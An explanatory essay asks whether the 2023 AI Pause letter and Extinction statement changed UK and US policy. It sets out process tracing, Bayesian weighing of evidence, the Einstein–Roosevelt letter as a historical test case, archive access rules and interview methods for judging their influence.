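# Did the 2023 AI risk statements change government policy? The evidence and how to measure it

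## What did the 2023 statements ask for, and what would count as changing policy?

In the spring of 2023, two non-profits published short public warnings about artificial intelligence, signed by many of the field's best-known researchers and executives. In March, the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, published an open letter (the Pause letter) asking for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a single sentence (the Extinction statement) whose signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

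Within months of the statements, the UK hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and both countries founded AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The timing doesn't establish that the statements contributed to any of this. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ministers and legislators may have been responding to systems they could try for themselves. To judge whether the statements changed policy, we first need to define what they asked for and what counts as a change.

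### The Pause letter

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became widely known a week later. It had just over 1,100 signatories when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, and 27,565 by 5 May, according to the full text, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, which builds generative models, also signed, as did a few researchers at DeepMind, but the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not.

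The signatories made these requests:

1. All AI labs should immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable, and include all key actors.
2. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.
3. Labs and independent experts should spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, under audit by outside experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".
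4. Researchers should turn their effort to making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and trustworthy.
5. Developers should help policymakers build up the governance of AI much faster, with at least seven elements:
   - new regulators dedicated to AI
   - oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
   - provenance and watermarking systems, which help people recognise synthetic content and trace leaked models
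   - auditing and certification
   - liability for harm that AI causes
   - public funding for technical safety research
   - well-resourced institutions to handle the economic and political disruption.

The headlines were about the first item, which is addressed to companies. Most of the letter's proposals for governments are in the last item. Six months later, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, was still protesting that the letter "wasn't just a warning".

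The central request was also imprecise, because the letter didn't specify how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, refers to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different criterion, since a smaller model can outperform a larger one. The institute also stressed that the request was narrow and wouldn't ban AI research in general or systems already on the market.

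The proposed regulations also changed over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause*, published on 12 April 2023, made seven recommendations that only partly overlap with the letter's seven elements. It gave preventing model leaks its own recommendation and left out the institutions for economic and political disruption. The letter called for oversight and tracking of computing power, while the April paper recommended regulating organisations' access to it. By September the institute wanted developers to register large accumulations of computing power and to obtain licences before deploying powerful systems. Anyone who scores later laws against "what the letter asked for" has to choose one of these versions in advance, or the laws will seem to match more closely than they do.

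Some of the Pause letter's ideas had appeared earlier. The letter quoted OpenAI, which had already written that independent review before training, and limits on the growth of computing power, might become important at some point. The letter insisted that this point had arrived. Some of its fiercest opponents wanted similar policies. That spring CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the letter with a reply from the DAIR Institute, written by the researchers behind a well-known 2021 critique of large language models. The reply accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of drawing attention away from harms that existing systems were already causing, but both documents called for more regulation and for watermarking and provenance tools. If a government later required watermarks, the requirement alone would not show which of the two had influenced it, if either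 had.

### The Extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Russell signed again. New signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had recently left Google, and the heads of the three leading AI labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates also signed, as did Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed. Musk and Wozniak did not sign either.

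Altman had complained that the Pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that the new statement was hardly more nuanced but had dropped the call for a pause. He suspected that this appealed to company heads, who could emphasise how powerful their technology was without limiting their own options. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that the statement was short because a long one can bury its message and "people might object to small details". It proposed no specific policies, but he hoped it would inspire further thought about measures that could reduce the risks.

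The statement therefore has no list of requests to compare with later laws. In the press release, Hendrycks spoke of guardrails, new institutions and international effort on the scale of nuclear diplomacy, but the signatories signed only the one-sentence statement. On a demanding reading, a global priority on a par with nuclear war implies treaties, inspectors and large budgets, and every government fell short of that in 2023. On a generous reading, a prime minister who mentions extinction in a speech has already complied. Because the wording supports both readings, it is hard to show that the statement failed, and claims that it succeeded are worth little until someone specifies what would have counted as failure.

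The organisers did have a more modest aim, which was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Common knowledge requires people who hold a view to know that others hold it too. This aim is testable in principle, but it concerns what people feel able to discuss rather than what a government decides.

### Why people signed

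A signature on the Pause letter is a poor guide to what the signer wanted. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories what they wanted for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course. They emailed 143 people, who were the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories, from retired academics to company heads.

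Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he saw that the main names on the letter could help it reach the public. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the free market.

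Their hopes for the letter depended on whom they thought it would reach. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner was thinking of developers, and believed the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had regulators in mind because he expected them, not a thousand signatures, to make a difference. Others wanted to reach the general public. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, would have been content with public attention to the risks "even if the moratorium failed".

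This group is small and self-selected, as the two students admit, and their figure of 50,000 signatures is far above the institute's own count. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, when the letter was already famous and no lab had paused, so some of the realism about the pause may be hindsight. But the conversations show that at least some signatories had the goal of "starting a conversation" months before the six-month deadline, which counts against the suspicion that people invented it in September to cover a defeat.

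### Success or failure?

When the six months ran out, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he viewed the letter as a success. He said it had had "more impact than I thought it would", and pointed to US Senate hearings with technology executives and the coming UK summit. He had not expected the companies to stop, because "no company can pause alone" while its competitors carry on. He gave much the same account in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), where he said his key goal was to make it respectable to ask whether development should slow down.

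In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, two other signatories agreed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, said the six months were "put on the table for concreteness", to get a discussion going. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, thought the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking foolish, had shifted to include AI's harms. Hurst's *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* reported that participants in a US Senate hearing had cited the letter and that the European Parliament had sent a formal reply.

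It was just as easy to conclude that the letter had failed. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) gave the headline verdict "It Didn't Work" and compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. Meta had since released Llama 2, and Anthropic had shown Claude 2. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, had already conceded on 30 May, in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023), that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In September, its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) included a critical assessment from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a signatory, who had seen plenty of talk and photo opportunities "but not enough action", and no new laws.

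Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) argued that the organisers had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had squandered their credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they would need.

Much of the case for the letter's success is a list of events that followed it. In its September review, the institute listed what had happened "since then": a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. A year after the letter, Aguirre added the executive order, the summit and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act in *The Pause Letter* (2024), but acknowledged that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Neither source gives evidence linking any of these events to the letter.

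*AISN #28*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter reviewing the year, claimed that the center's own statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK". As evidence, it cited British prime minister Rishi Sunak's response that his government was "looking very carefully at this" and the White House press secretary's answer to a question about the statement. These reactions show that the statement reached both governments, but not whether it changed anyone's thinking in either.

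In June 2026, after Anthropic had itself raised the idea of a pause, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) judged the 2023 letter by a different standard, namely whether its fears were justified. It observed that humans were still around and that unemployment was only 4.3%. Whether the fears were justified has little bearing on the letter's influence, because a government can act on a mistaken warning or ignore a correct one.

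### Five things a statement might change

Tegmark and Gizmodo could both be right, because they were judging different things. "Changing policy" can mean at least five kinds of change, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Level | What changes | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much time officials, legislators and the press give to the subject | Hearings, parliamentary questions, news coverage |
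| Framing | What they take the problem to be | Speeches about losing control of AI, where earlier ones dealt with bias or jobs |
| Policy instrument | Which tool they choose | A bill with licences or compulsory audits in place of voluntary guidance |
| Adoption | Whether a government formally decides | A signed order, a statute, a new body with a budget |
| Effects in practice | What developers do differently as a result | A postponed training run, a model held back after a failed test |

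Tegmark, Häggström and Osborne made claims about attention and framing. Gizmodo's verdict and most of Marcus's complaint are about effects in practice. Marcus's point about new laws is about adoption. Hardly anyone in September 2023 was arguing about the choice of policy instrument, although that is where the letter's list of seven elements would have had an effect.

The press reviews mostly checked whether companies had stopped training large models, not whether government policy had changed. Hendrycks, like Tegmark, thought no company would stop voluntarily while its rivals kept going. If they were right, the labs' behaviour is evidence about competition between them, and the request that matters here is the one for a moratorium. No government imposed one, so the Pause letter's best-known demand failed with governments as well as with companies. Whether the letter succeeded on the seven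 regulatory elements is less clear, since that depends partly on what governments were already planning.

The same event can count as a success on one level and a failure on another. In the summer of 2023, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. Axios listed these as one sign that the letter's organisers were making progress, but Aguirre, one of the organisers, dismissed them as "not nearly up to the task". The White House had paid attention and adopted a measure, but the measure consisted only of promises, and Aguirre expected it to have little practical effect.

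The levels do not have to follow one another in order. If Reiner was right that the letter gave cautious companies an excuse, it could have affected practice without a law. Attention can also rise for a year without producing a law. And a change of framing is not necessarily an improvement. Meyer objected that both statements directed attention to distant dangers and away from propaganda and bias, and the DAIR reply had made a similar complaint about the Pause letter. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the verdict of failure, because a letter that nobody heeded could not have distracted anyone. Calling the statements harmful assumes that they made a difference, as does calling them a triumph.

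### What it means to make a difference

Suppose a car hits a cyclist on a street corner in February. The accident prompts residents to petition their town council in March for a pedestrian crossing there, and the council paints one in June. The residents credit their petition, but the councillors had also read about the accident.

The petition's influence is the difference between what the council did and what it would have done without the petition, which is called the counterfactual. No one can observe the counterfactual, so any view of it has to rest on indirect evidence, such as the minutes of the February meeting. The petition may be responsible for the whole crossing, or its influence may be smaller, such as getting the crossing built in June instead of September, or getting a crossing instead of a speed bump. If the council had ordered the same crossing for June before the petition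 arrived, the petition had no influence, even if the mayor reads it aloud at the opening.

Attribution is the claim that the petition produced the crossing. Contribution is the weaker claim that the petition was one of several causes, along with the accident and perhaps spare money in the roads budget. The accident is a confounder because it could explain both the petition and the crossing, making them look more closely connected than they are.

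The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed the people who wrote and signed the 2023 statements, but they could also have alarmed officials directly, so the statements may not have caused the policy changes that followed. Tegmark's Senate hearings and summit came after both the letter and GPT-4. Reiner had the same difficulty judging the letter's effect on companies. He told Struckman and Kupiec that "it's impossible to know whether they would've rushed even faster" without the letter, but added that he thought they had slowed down. He may be right, but he had no way to check what they would have done otherwise.

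The effects of the two statements are also hard to separate. They were published ten weeks apart, many of the same people signed both, and Tegmark believes that the Pause letter had made it socially acceptable to voice alarm about AI. If he is right, the Pause letter may have helped the Extinction statement attract signatories, and would deserve part of the credit for any influence that statement had on the British or US government. It is therefore more realistic to test whether either text contributed to government decisions in the autumn of 2023 than whether either was the sole cause.

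## How can process tracing show that a statement caused a decision?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular cause, so researchers who want to explain a single decision look for the traces its causes left. If the residents' petition led the council to build the crossing, somebody at the council read it, somebody raised it at a meeting and somebody changed a plan, and most of these steps would have left a record. Process tracing means working out what the records should contain if a causal claim is true, and then checking them. In *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, the political scientist Andrew Bennett compares it to detective work and writes that the researcher asks at each stage who should have conveyed "what information to whom, when, and with what effect".

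### From statement to decision

If a public statement by scientists changes policy, it probably does so in four steps, each with its own traces:

1. The statement reaches an official through the press or a briefing. It might turn up in a daily press summary, a forwarded email or a diary entry for a meeting with a signatory.
2. The official comes to see the problem differently. Notes or speeches on the same subject from before and after the statement should differ.
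3. The official proposes something new or revises an existing plan. Dated drafts should show what changed and when, and comments in the margin may show why.
4. The government adopts the proposal. The advice to the minister and the minutes of the meeting should set out the reasons.

A change of mind is the hardest of these steps to document, because people rarely record that they have changed their minds. This makes it easy to document only the publicity and the decision and assume everything in between, as the Future of Life Institute did in its lists of what had happened since the Pause letter.

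The researcher then does the same for the rival explanations. Officials may have tried ChatGPT themselves, civil servants may have been drafting the same policy since the previous year, companies may have lobbied for it, or another government may have moved first. Each of these should have left traces too, and Bennett warns against searching hard for one explanation's traces and only briefly for the others'. Scholars often skip this comparison. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, looked at 56 articles from two leading journals of environmental politics and found that only ten made some effort to test rival explanations against concrete evidence. Three of those ten dismissed the rivals almost at once.

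The *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article* (2019) points out that rival explanations need not exclude each other. For example, GPT-4 and the Pause letter could both have alarmed the same minister. The researcher therefore needs a set of claims that cannot all be true, though the claims can share causes. "GPT-4 would have produced this decision without the letter" and "GPT-4 produced it only in combination with the letter" involve the same two causes, but they differ on whether the decision would have happened without the letter.

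The search should also start early. Bennett suggests beginning when the people involved first heard of a measure, including through leaks and rumours. For an open letter, this may be weeks before publication, when the organisers were collecting signatures. Looking further back also shows what officials were already planning.

### Four tests

Some traces are much stronger evidence than others. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of a causal claim, which Bennett and David Collier later refined. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it. The examples below use the petition for a pedestrian crossing.

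| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It becomes slightly more plausible | It becomes slightly less plausible | The councillor who proposed the crossing lives on a street where many residents signed |
| Hoop | It survives, with little extra support | It is finished, or nearly so | The petition arrived before the council ordered the crossing |
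| Smoking gun | It has strong support | It loses little | An engineer's email explains that the council leader wanted a speed bump until she read the petition |
| Doubly decisive | It is right and its rivals are wrong | It is wrong | A complete recording of the private meeting where councillors made up their minds |

How a piece of evidence is classified depends on what the researcher already knows. The engineer's email is a smoking gun if engineers in that town write frankly to each other, but a straw in the wind if they routinely credit residents with the council's ideas.

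Hoop tests also vary in difficulty. The claim that the Pause letter influenced the UK summit requires the letter to have come first, but any event in the autumn of 2023 would pass that test. A harder test would require the plans for the summit to have changed after officials read the letter.

Doubly decisive evidence is rare in politics, so researchers usually have to combine several weaker tests to get the same result. They use hoop tests to rule out rival explanations until only one remains. This works only if the correct explanation was among those they considered, which they cannot guarantee.

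### The Bayesian version

The four tests are rough versions of a rule from probability theory, Bayes' theorem. For two competing explanations, the rule is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds express how much more probable a researcher considers the claim than its rival before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds express the same judgement afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. In symbols, for a claim H, a rival R and evidence E:

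P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)]

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the petition made the difference and that the council would have built the same crossing anyway, so her prior odds are 1:1. She then learns that the engineer redrew the plans two days after the petition arrived. She puts the chance of this at 60% if the petition mattered and 10% if it did not, a ratio of six to one. Multiplying her prior odds by six gives 6:1, or a probability of 86%. A more sceptical colleague who started at 1:9, or 10%, and accepts the same estimates moves to 6:9, or 40%. They still disagree only because their prior odds were different.

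Next she learns that the mayor thanked the petitioners at the opening. Thanking voters is easy, so the mayor would probably have done it whether the petition had won the crossing or the council had planned it all along. If the chance is 90% either way, the likelihood ratio is one and the odds stay at 6:1. The speech fits the claim but doesn't support it. Evidence that fits a claim can even count against it. If a remark had a 45% chance under the claim and a 90% chance under the rival explanation, hearing it would halve the odds.

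This matters when assessing the reasons governments give. Fairfield and Charman discuss the Australian government of John Howard, which resisted ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and cited the absence of the United States. If fear of free-riding by other countries drives climate policy, we would expect a government to give that reason. But a pro-business government that opposed the treaty for domestic reasons might also have used the American absence as a convenient excuse. Because such a government could have picked a different excuse, such as energy prices, the reason Howard's government gave slightly favours the free-riding explanation. Fairfield and Charman rate this as weak to moderate evidence. A minister who cites a famous statement by scientists to justify a policy provides much the same kind of evidence.

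In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) recommend that, for any testimony, researchers treat the fact that a particular person said it as the evidence and ask how likely that person was to say it under each explanation. Their example is a presidential adviser who tells an interviewer that Congress passed a pension reform because of the president's appeals to the public. If the president's staff had in fact bribed members of Congress, the adviser might well have told the same story.

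The same article warns against counting one story twice. Likelihood ratios multiply, so three independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds raise them eightfold. But if a newspaper credits a decision to an open letter, and an official who read the newspaper later repeats the claim in an interview, the interview adds little evidence.

The formula also shows how strong a test is, which its name can obscure. If a claim has a 95% chance of passing a hoop test when it is true and a 50% chance when it is false, passing nearly doubles the odds that it is true, while failing cuts them to a tenth. In one of Bennett's examples of a smoking gun, the evidence has a 20% chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 5% chance otherwise, so finding it multiplies the odds by four. Fairfield and Charman object that this is far too weak to be called a smoking gun. They would drop the four categories,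 because evidence supports a claim by degrees, and measure its strength in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The redrawn plans would score about 8 decibels. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 for decisive evidence, which is a thousand times more likely under one explanation than under the other.

### Can anyone justify the numbers?

The researcher's 60% and 10% are guesses. Life insurers can estimate probabilities from large amounts of data, as Bennett notes, but no one has comparable records of councils with and without petitions. Fairfield and Charman concede that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They suggest several ways to reduce its effect, such as starting from equal odds, repeating the calculation with different starting odds, or publishing only the likelihood ratios and letting readers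 supply their own priors.

The political scientist Sherry Zaks argued in *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020) that the method's advocates gave researchers too little guidance and too few warnings. She later tried the method on an invented murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. She gave equal prior probabilities to three stories: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to a place where Adam was waiting. A witness had apparently seen Adam's car nearby, a credit card receipt put Bertrand in a restaurant elsewhere, and Bertrand had left the victim a voicemail asking for a delivery near the scene. Using probabilities that she considered fairly conservative, she put the chance of a conspiracy at 92%, although no evidence connected the two men.

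This certainty came from the voicemail, the only evidence that favoured a conspiracy over Adam acting alone. Zaks had judged it twelve times more likely if Adam and Bertrand had conspired, but had judged the car and the receipt equally likely either way. She had also given an elaborate plot the same starting probability as a simple crime. The example shows how easily thin evidence can produce an impressive percentage. It also supports the main defence of the method, that explicit numbers let critics find the assumption they reject.

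Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, makes a limited case for calculating probabilities. To his knowledge, no one has proposed writing up a formal calculation for every piece of evidence in a case. He expects most researchers to use the logic informally, or to calculate only for one or two important items. He would like to test whether groups make better estimates than individual scholars, but his application for funding failed, and there is no set of correct answers to check the estimates against. In the same symposium, Alan Jacobs argued for more formality. If researchers derived their probabilities from a written model of how they think politics works, he argued, their estimates would at least be consistent with each other, and readers could inspect the model.

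For a question like whether the 2023 statements influenced policy, likelihood ratios are mainly useful for ranking evidence. A conclusion is useful if it holds whether a ratio is three or ten, but if it holds only when the ratio is six, the researcher should leave the question open.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Historians can apply the method to an older warning from scientists, because most of the relevant files are now open. In the summer of 1939, the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, wrote that uranium might become "a new and important source of energy in the immediate future" and might also be used to make extremely powerful bombs. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to stay in touch with the physicists, look into supplies of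 uranium ore and help find money for experiments, partly from private donors, but he did not ask for a programme to build a bomb.

The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020) says the letter "led to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque says the letter was undoubtedly vital. To test these claims, it helps to separate two of Roosevelt's decisions. In October 1939 he set up a committee to look into uranium, and in June 1942 he approved a full programme to produce bombs.

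The evidence that the letter led to the committee is strong. The outbreak of war delayed delivery until mid-October, when Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the president, brought the letter to him. A timeline in The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, dates Roosevelt's thanks to Einstein to 19 October and the committee's meeting to 21 October. In his reply, quoted by HistoryNet, Roosevelt wrote that he had convened a board to "thoroughly investigate the possibilities of your suggestion". Szilard attended the first meeting, as did Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, two other Hungarian-born physicists who had worked with him on the approach to Einstein. Together, the reply, the dates and the list of attendees come close to a smoking gun, because it would be hard to explain otherwise why Roosevelt formed this committee that week.

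The most famous piece of evidence is weaker because it comes from Sachs and makes his own role look good. In the usual story, Roosevelt tells Sachs that the point is to stop the Nazis from blowing America up, then tells his aide, "This requires action."

The letter almost certainly influenced the committee's timing and membership, but Roosevelt might have set up something similar without it. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, notes that the president had already heard about nuclear fission.

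If the letter led to the Manhattan Project, the committee should have moved the work towards a bomb, but the evidence for this step is weak. According to HistoryNet, the administration approved only $6,000 over the following months for experiments with graphite and uranium, and Szilard grew impatient. In the spring of 1940 Einstein was still writing letters, now arguing that a properly funded organisation would work much faster than loose cooperation between universities and government departments. Wellerstein recounts that by early 1941 the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were feasible in theory but unlikely any time soon. It had not convinced the scientists who ran government research that a bomb was worth trying to build. He thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945 if nothing had changed after that.

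The push came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee, the counterpart of Roosevelt's committee, had found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans believed. The physicist Mark Oliphant travelled to the United States to make sure the Americans understood this, and in late 1941 he got the attention of Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser. Bush and several leading physicists took over the uranium work from Roosevelt's committee, sped it up and made it much more secret. Roosevelt approved a larger research effort that autumn, and the decision to produce bombs followed in June 1942.

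On 9 October 1941, Roosevelt approved an expanded research programme. The decision to build a bomb came eight months later, though the Spokesman-Review dates it to that day. Anyone tracing causes needs to separate the two decisions, because the research could still have ended in a report without a bomb being built.

The claim that the letter produced the Manhattan Project through the committee therefore does badly on its hoop test, since the committee's findings gave little reason to build a bomb. The letter may have contributed in a smaller way. The committee kept some American physicists working on uranium, and Bush had an existing programme to take over, which might have saved him time. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb might well have arrived at about the same date without the letter, though he warns that nobody can change one thing in the past and know what would have followed. The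 Nuclear Museum acknowledges the MAUD report but still calls the letter vital. It points out that Roosevelt quickly set up the first committee and that a more serious one followed in 1941. This argument relies on the order of events and leaves out the two years in which little happened.

The letter is famous partly because of the US government. After the war, officials inserted it into many early copies of the Smyth Report, the official account of how the United States built the bomb. Wellerstein sees this as a form of self-justification, because the public regarded Einstein as a genius and a pacifist, and few people would argue if he had thought the bomb necessary. Political scientists use the term "symbolic use" for citing an expert to justify a decision already made for other reasons. Anyone who judged the letter's influence by the government's distribution of it in 1945 would have greatly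 overestimated that influence.

Even with open archives, historians can show what Roosevelt received and approved but have little evidence of what he thought. He kept no diary and rarely explained himself. His approval of the production programme survives as "VB OK FDR", scrawled on a covering note. Bush also often presented his own ideas as the president's.

The influence of the 2023 statements is in one respect harder to trace than that of Einstein's letter, which went privately to one person, who replied. An official who heard about the Extinction statement on the radio might have taken it seriously without ever mentioning it in writing.

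### Which records would settle 2023, and when will they open?

The most useful documents would be three versions of the same plan, one written before the Pause letter, one between the two statements and one after the Extinction statement. If a proposal for a summit or an executive order looked the same in all three, the statements probably did not shape its content. If it changed, the covering notes to ministers or the president might explain why. Diaries and briefings for meetings with signatories would show who brought the argument to government, and emails between officials would show whether they took it seriously or only found it useful to quote.

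Few of these papers are public. Anyone can request government records in both countries now, but the exemptions cover much of the advice a historian would most like to see.

| Records | Law | When they open |
|---|---|---|
| UK departments and the prime minister's office, on request | Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Now, though officials may withhold policy advice if the public interest favours secrecy |
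| The same records, through the National Archives | Public Records Act 1958, as amended in 2010 | Around the end of 2043, apart from sensitive papers |
| US agencies, including the Commerce Department | Freedom of Information Act | Now, though agencies may withhold internal deliberations for 25 years |
| President Biden's White House | Presidential Records Act of 1978 | Requests from 20 January 2030, but confidential advice may stay closed until January 2037 |

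In Britain, the case for withholding advice usually weakens once ministers have announced a policy, and anyone whose request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner. A separate exemption protects relations with other countries. It could cover much of the correspondence about an international summit, and it does not lapse after twenty years. In the United States, classified papers can stay closed for longer than the periods in the table, and presidential libraries often take years to process a request. Until governments open the files, researchers depend mostly on published documents, material released on request, and interviews.

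The delay gives researchers a chance to write down what they expect the drafts and memos to contain under each explanation of the 2023 statements' role, before anyone knows which explanation the files will support. Bennett notes that social scientists usually choose their tests after the event, while people who design a programme can decide in advance what evidence would show that it worked.

Failing to find a document is weak evidence that a statement had no effect when most of the archive is closed. *Process tracing briefing*, by TASO, a British centre that evaluates higher education programmes, borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket. Finding none is good evidence that the pocket is empty, because a hand would have felt the coins. A search of a mostly closed archive could easily miss a note that exists. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an official wrote a note linking a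 decision to one of the statements if the statement mattered, and a 10% chance if it did not. In a complete and open archive, failing to find such a note would lower the probability that the statement mattered from 50% to 31% (odds of 4:9). If the government has so far released only one such note in ten, the same failure would lower it from 50% to 49%.

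## What can policymakers' own accounts show?

Most of the officials who worked on the summit, the executive order and the safety institutes are still alive, so researchers can interview them instead of waiting for the archives to open. Interviews can also cover what the files leave out, such as how an official came to see a problem differently.

People often describe their own changes of mind inaccurately, and many of those involved in 2023 have a reason to prefer one version of events. How much a researcher can learn from interviews therefore depends on whom they ask, how they order the questions and what other evidence can confirm the answers.

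### Three accounts of one decision

In 1999 the researchers Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren proposed a method called EAR for assessing a group's influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) explains that the method compares the group's view of its own influence (ego-perception), the view of other important participants (alter-perception), and the researcher's analysis. The researcher uses process tracing to check the first two.

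The Center for AI Safety has already given its view that the Extinction statement significantly affected the thinking of leaders in both countries. The other participants would include the civil servants who planned the summit, the executives they consulted and critics who thought talk of extinction was a distraction. The researcher would then compare these accounts with drafts, diaries and emails.

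The comparison is useful because the participants' biases differ. A campaign group may exaggerate its influence to impress members, or play it down to keep opponents from organising. Officials like to appear independent, and Dür quotes a survey of the field on their "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence". Participants also misjudge each other. When Dür and a colleague studied European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that they had little influence and business had a great deal, while business lobbyists complained of the reverse.

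Dür points out that researchers using several methods still have to decide what to do when the results conflict. Agreement can also mislead if the organisers and officials all based their accounts on the same newspaper article.

Success also affects how people judge influence. Brookings' *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (2016) found that people rated advocacy groups on the winning side of a legislative battle as more effective than those on the losing side. Those ratings may have been right, since effective groups should win more often, but a group can get credit for backing a side that would have won anyway. The UK held a summit, so anyone who had called for one is likely to look influential in hindsight.

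### Asking about causes before naming the statement

An interviewer who begins by asking whether the Extinction statement influenced the summit suggests an answer. It is better to first ask officials what caused the decision and see whether they mention the statement themselves.

Advocacy evaluators have a version of this approach called the bellwether method, which the Harvard Family Research Project developed. Innovation Network's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* describes it as interviewing influential people whose jobs require them to follow many policy issues. At least some have no connection to the topic being studied, and none know in advance that it will come up. According to AEA365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, interviewees expect to discuss a range of issues, which gives a more objective picture of where the issue being studied ranks among their concerns.

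Likelihood ratios let us compare prompted and unprompted answers as evidence. Suppose an official has a 50% chance of mentioning the Extinction statement unprompted if it contributed to a decision, and a 10% chance if it did not. An unprompted mention would then make the odds that the statement contributed five times higher. When asked directly whether the statement contributed, the official might say yes 90% of the time if it did and 60% if it did not, because agreeing is easy and the statement is famous. A yes would then make the odds only 1.5 times higher.

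An interviewer studying the summit could use this order:

1. What were you working on at the start of 2023, and what were your plans for the rest of the year?
2. When did you first hear someone suggest a summit, and who was it?
3. Did your view of AI change that spring? If so, what were you reading or discussing at the time?
4. Who opposed the idea, and what changed their minds?
5. Did any of these matter: ChatGPT, GPT-4, meetings with companies, the Pause letter, the Extinction statement?

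The last question lists the statements among several other possible causes. The researcher can also use the names and approximate dates from the earlier answers to search the files.

Some officials will mention the open letters unprompted even if the letters made no difference. Anyone who agrees to an interview about AI policy in 2023 will probably expect a question about them, and famous texts come to mind easily.

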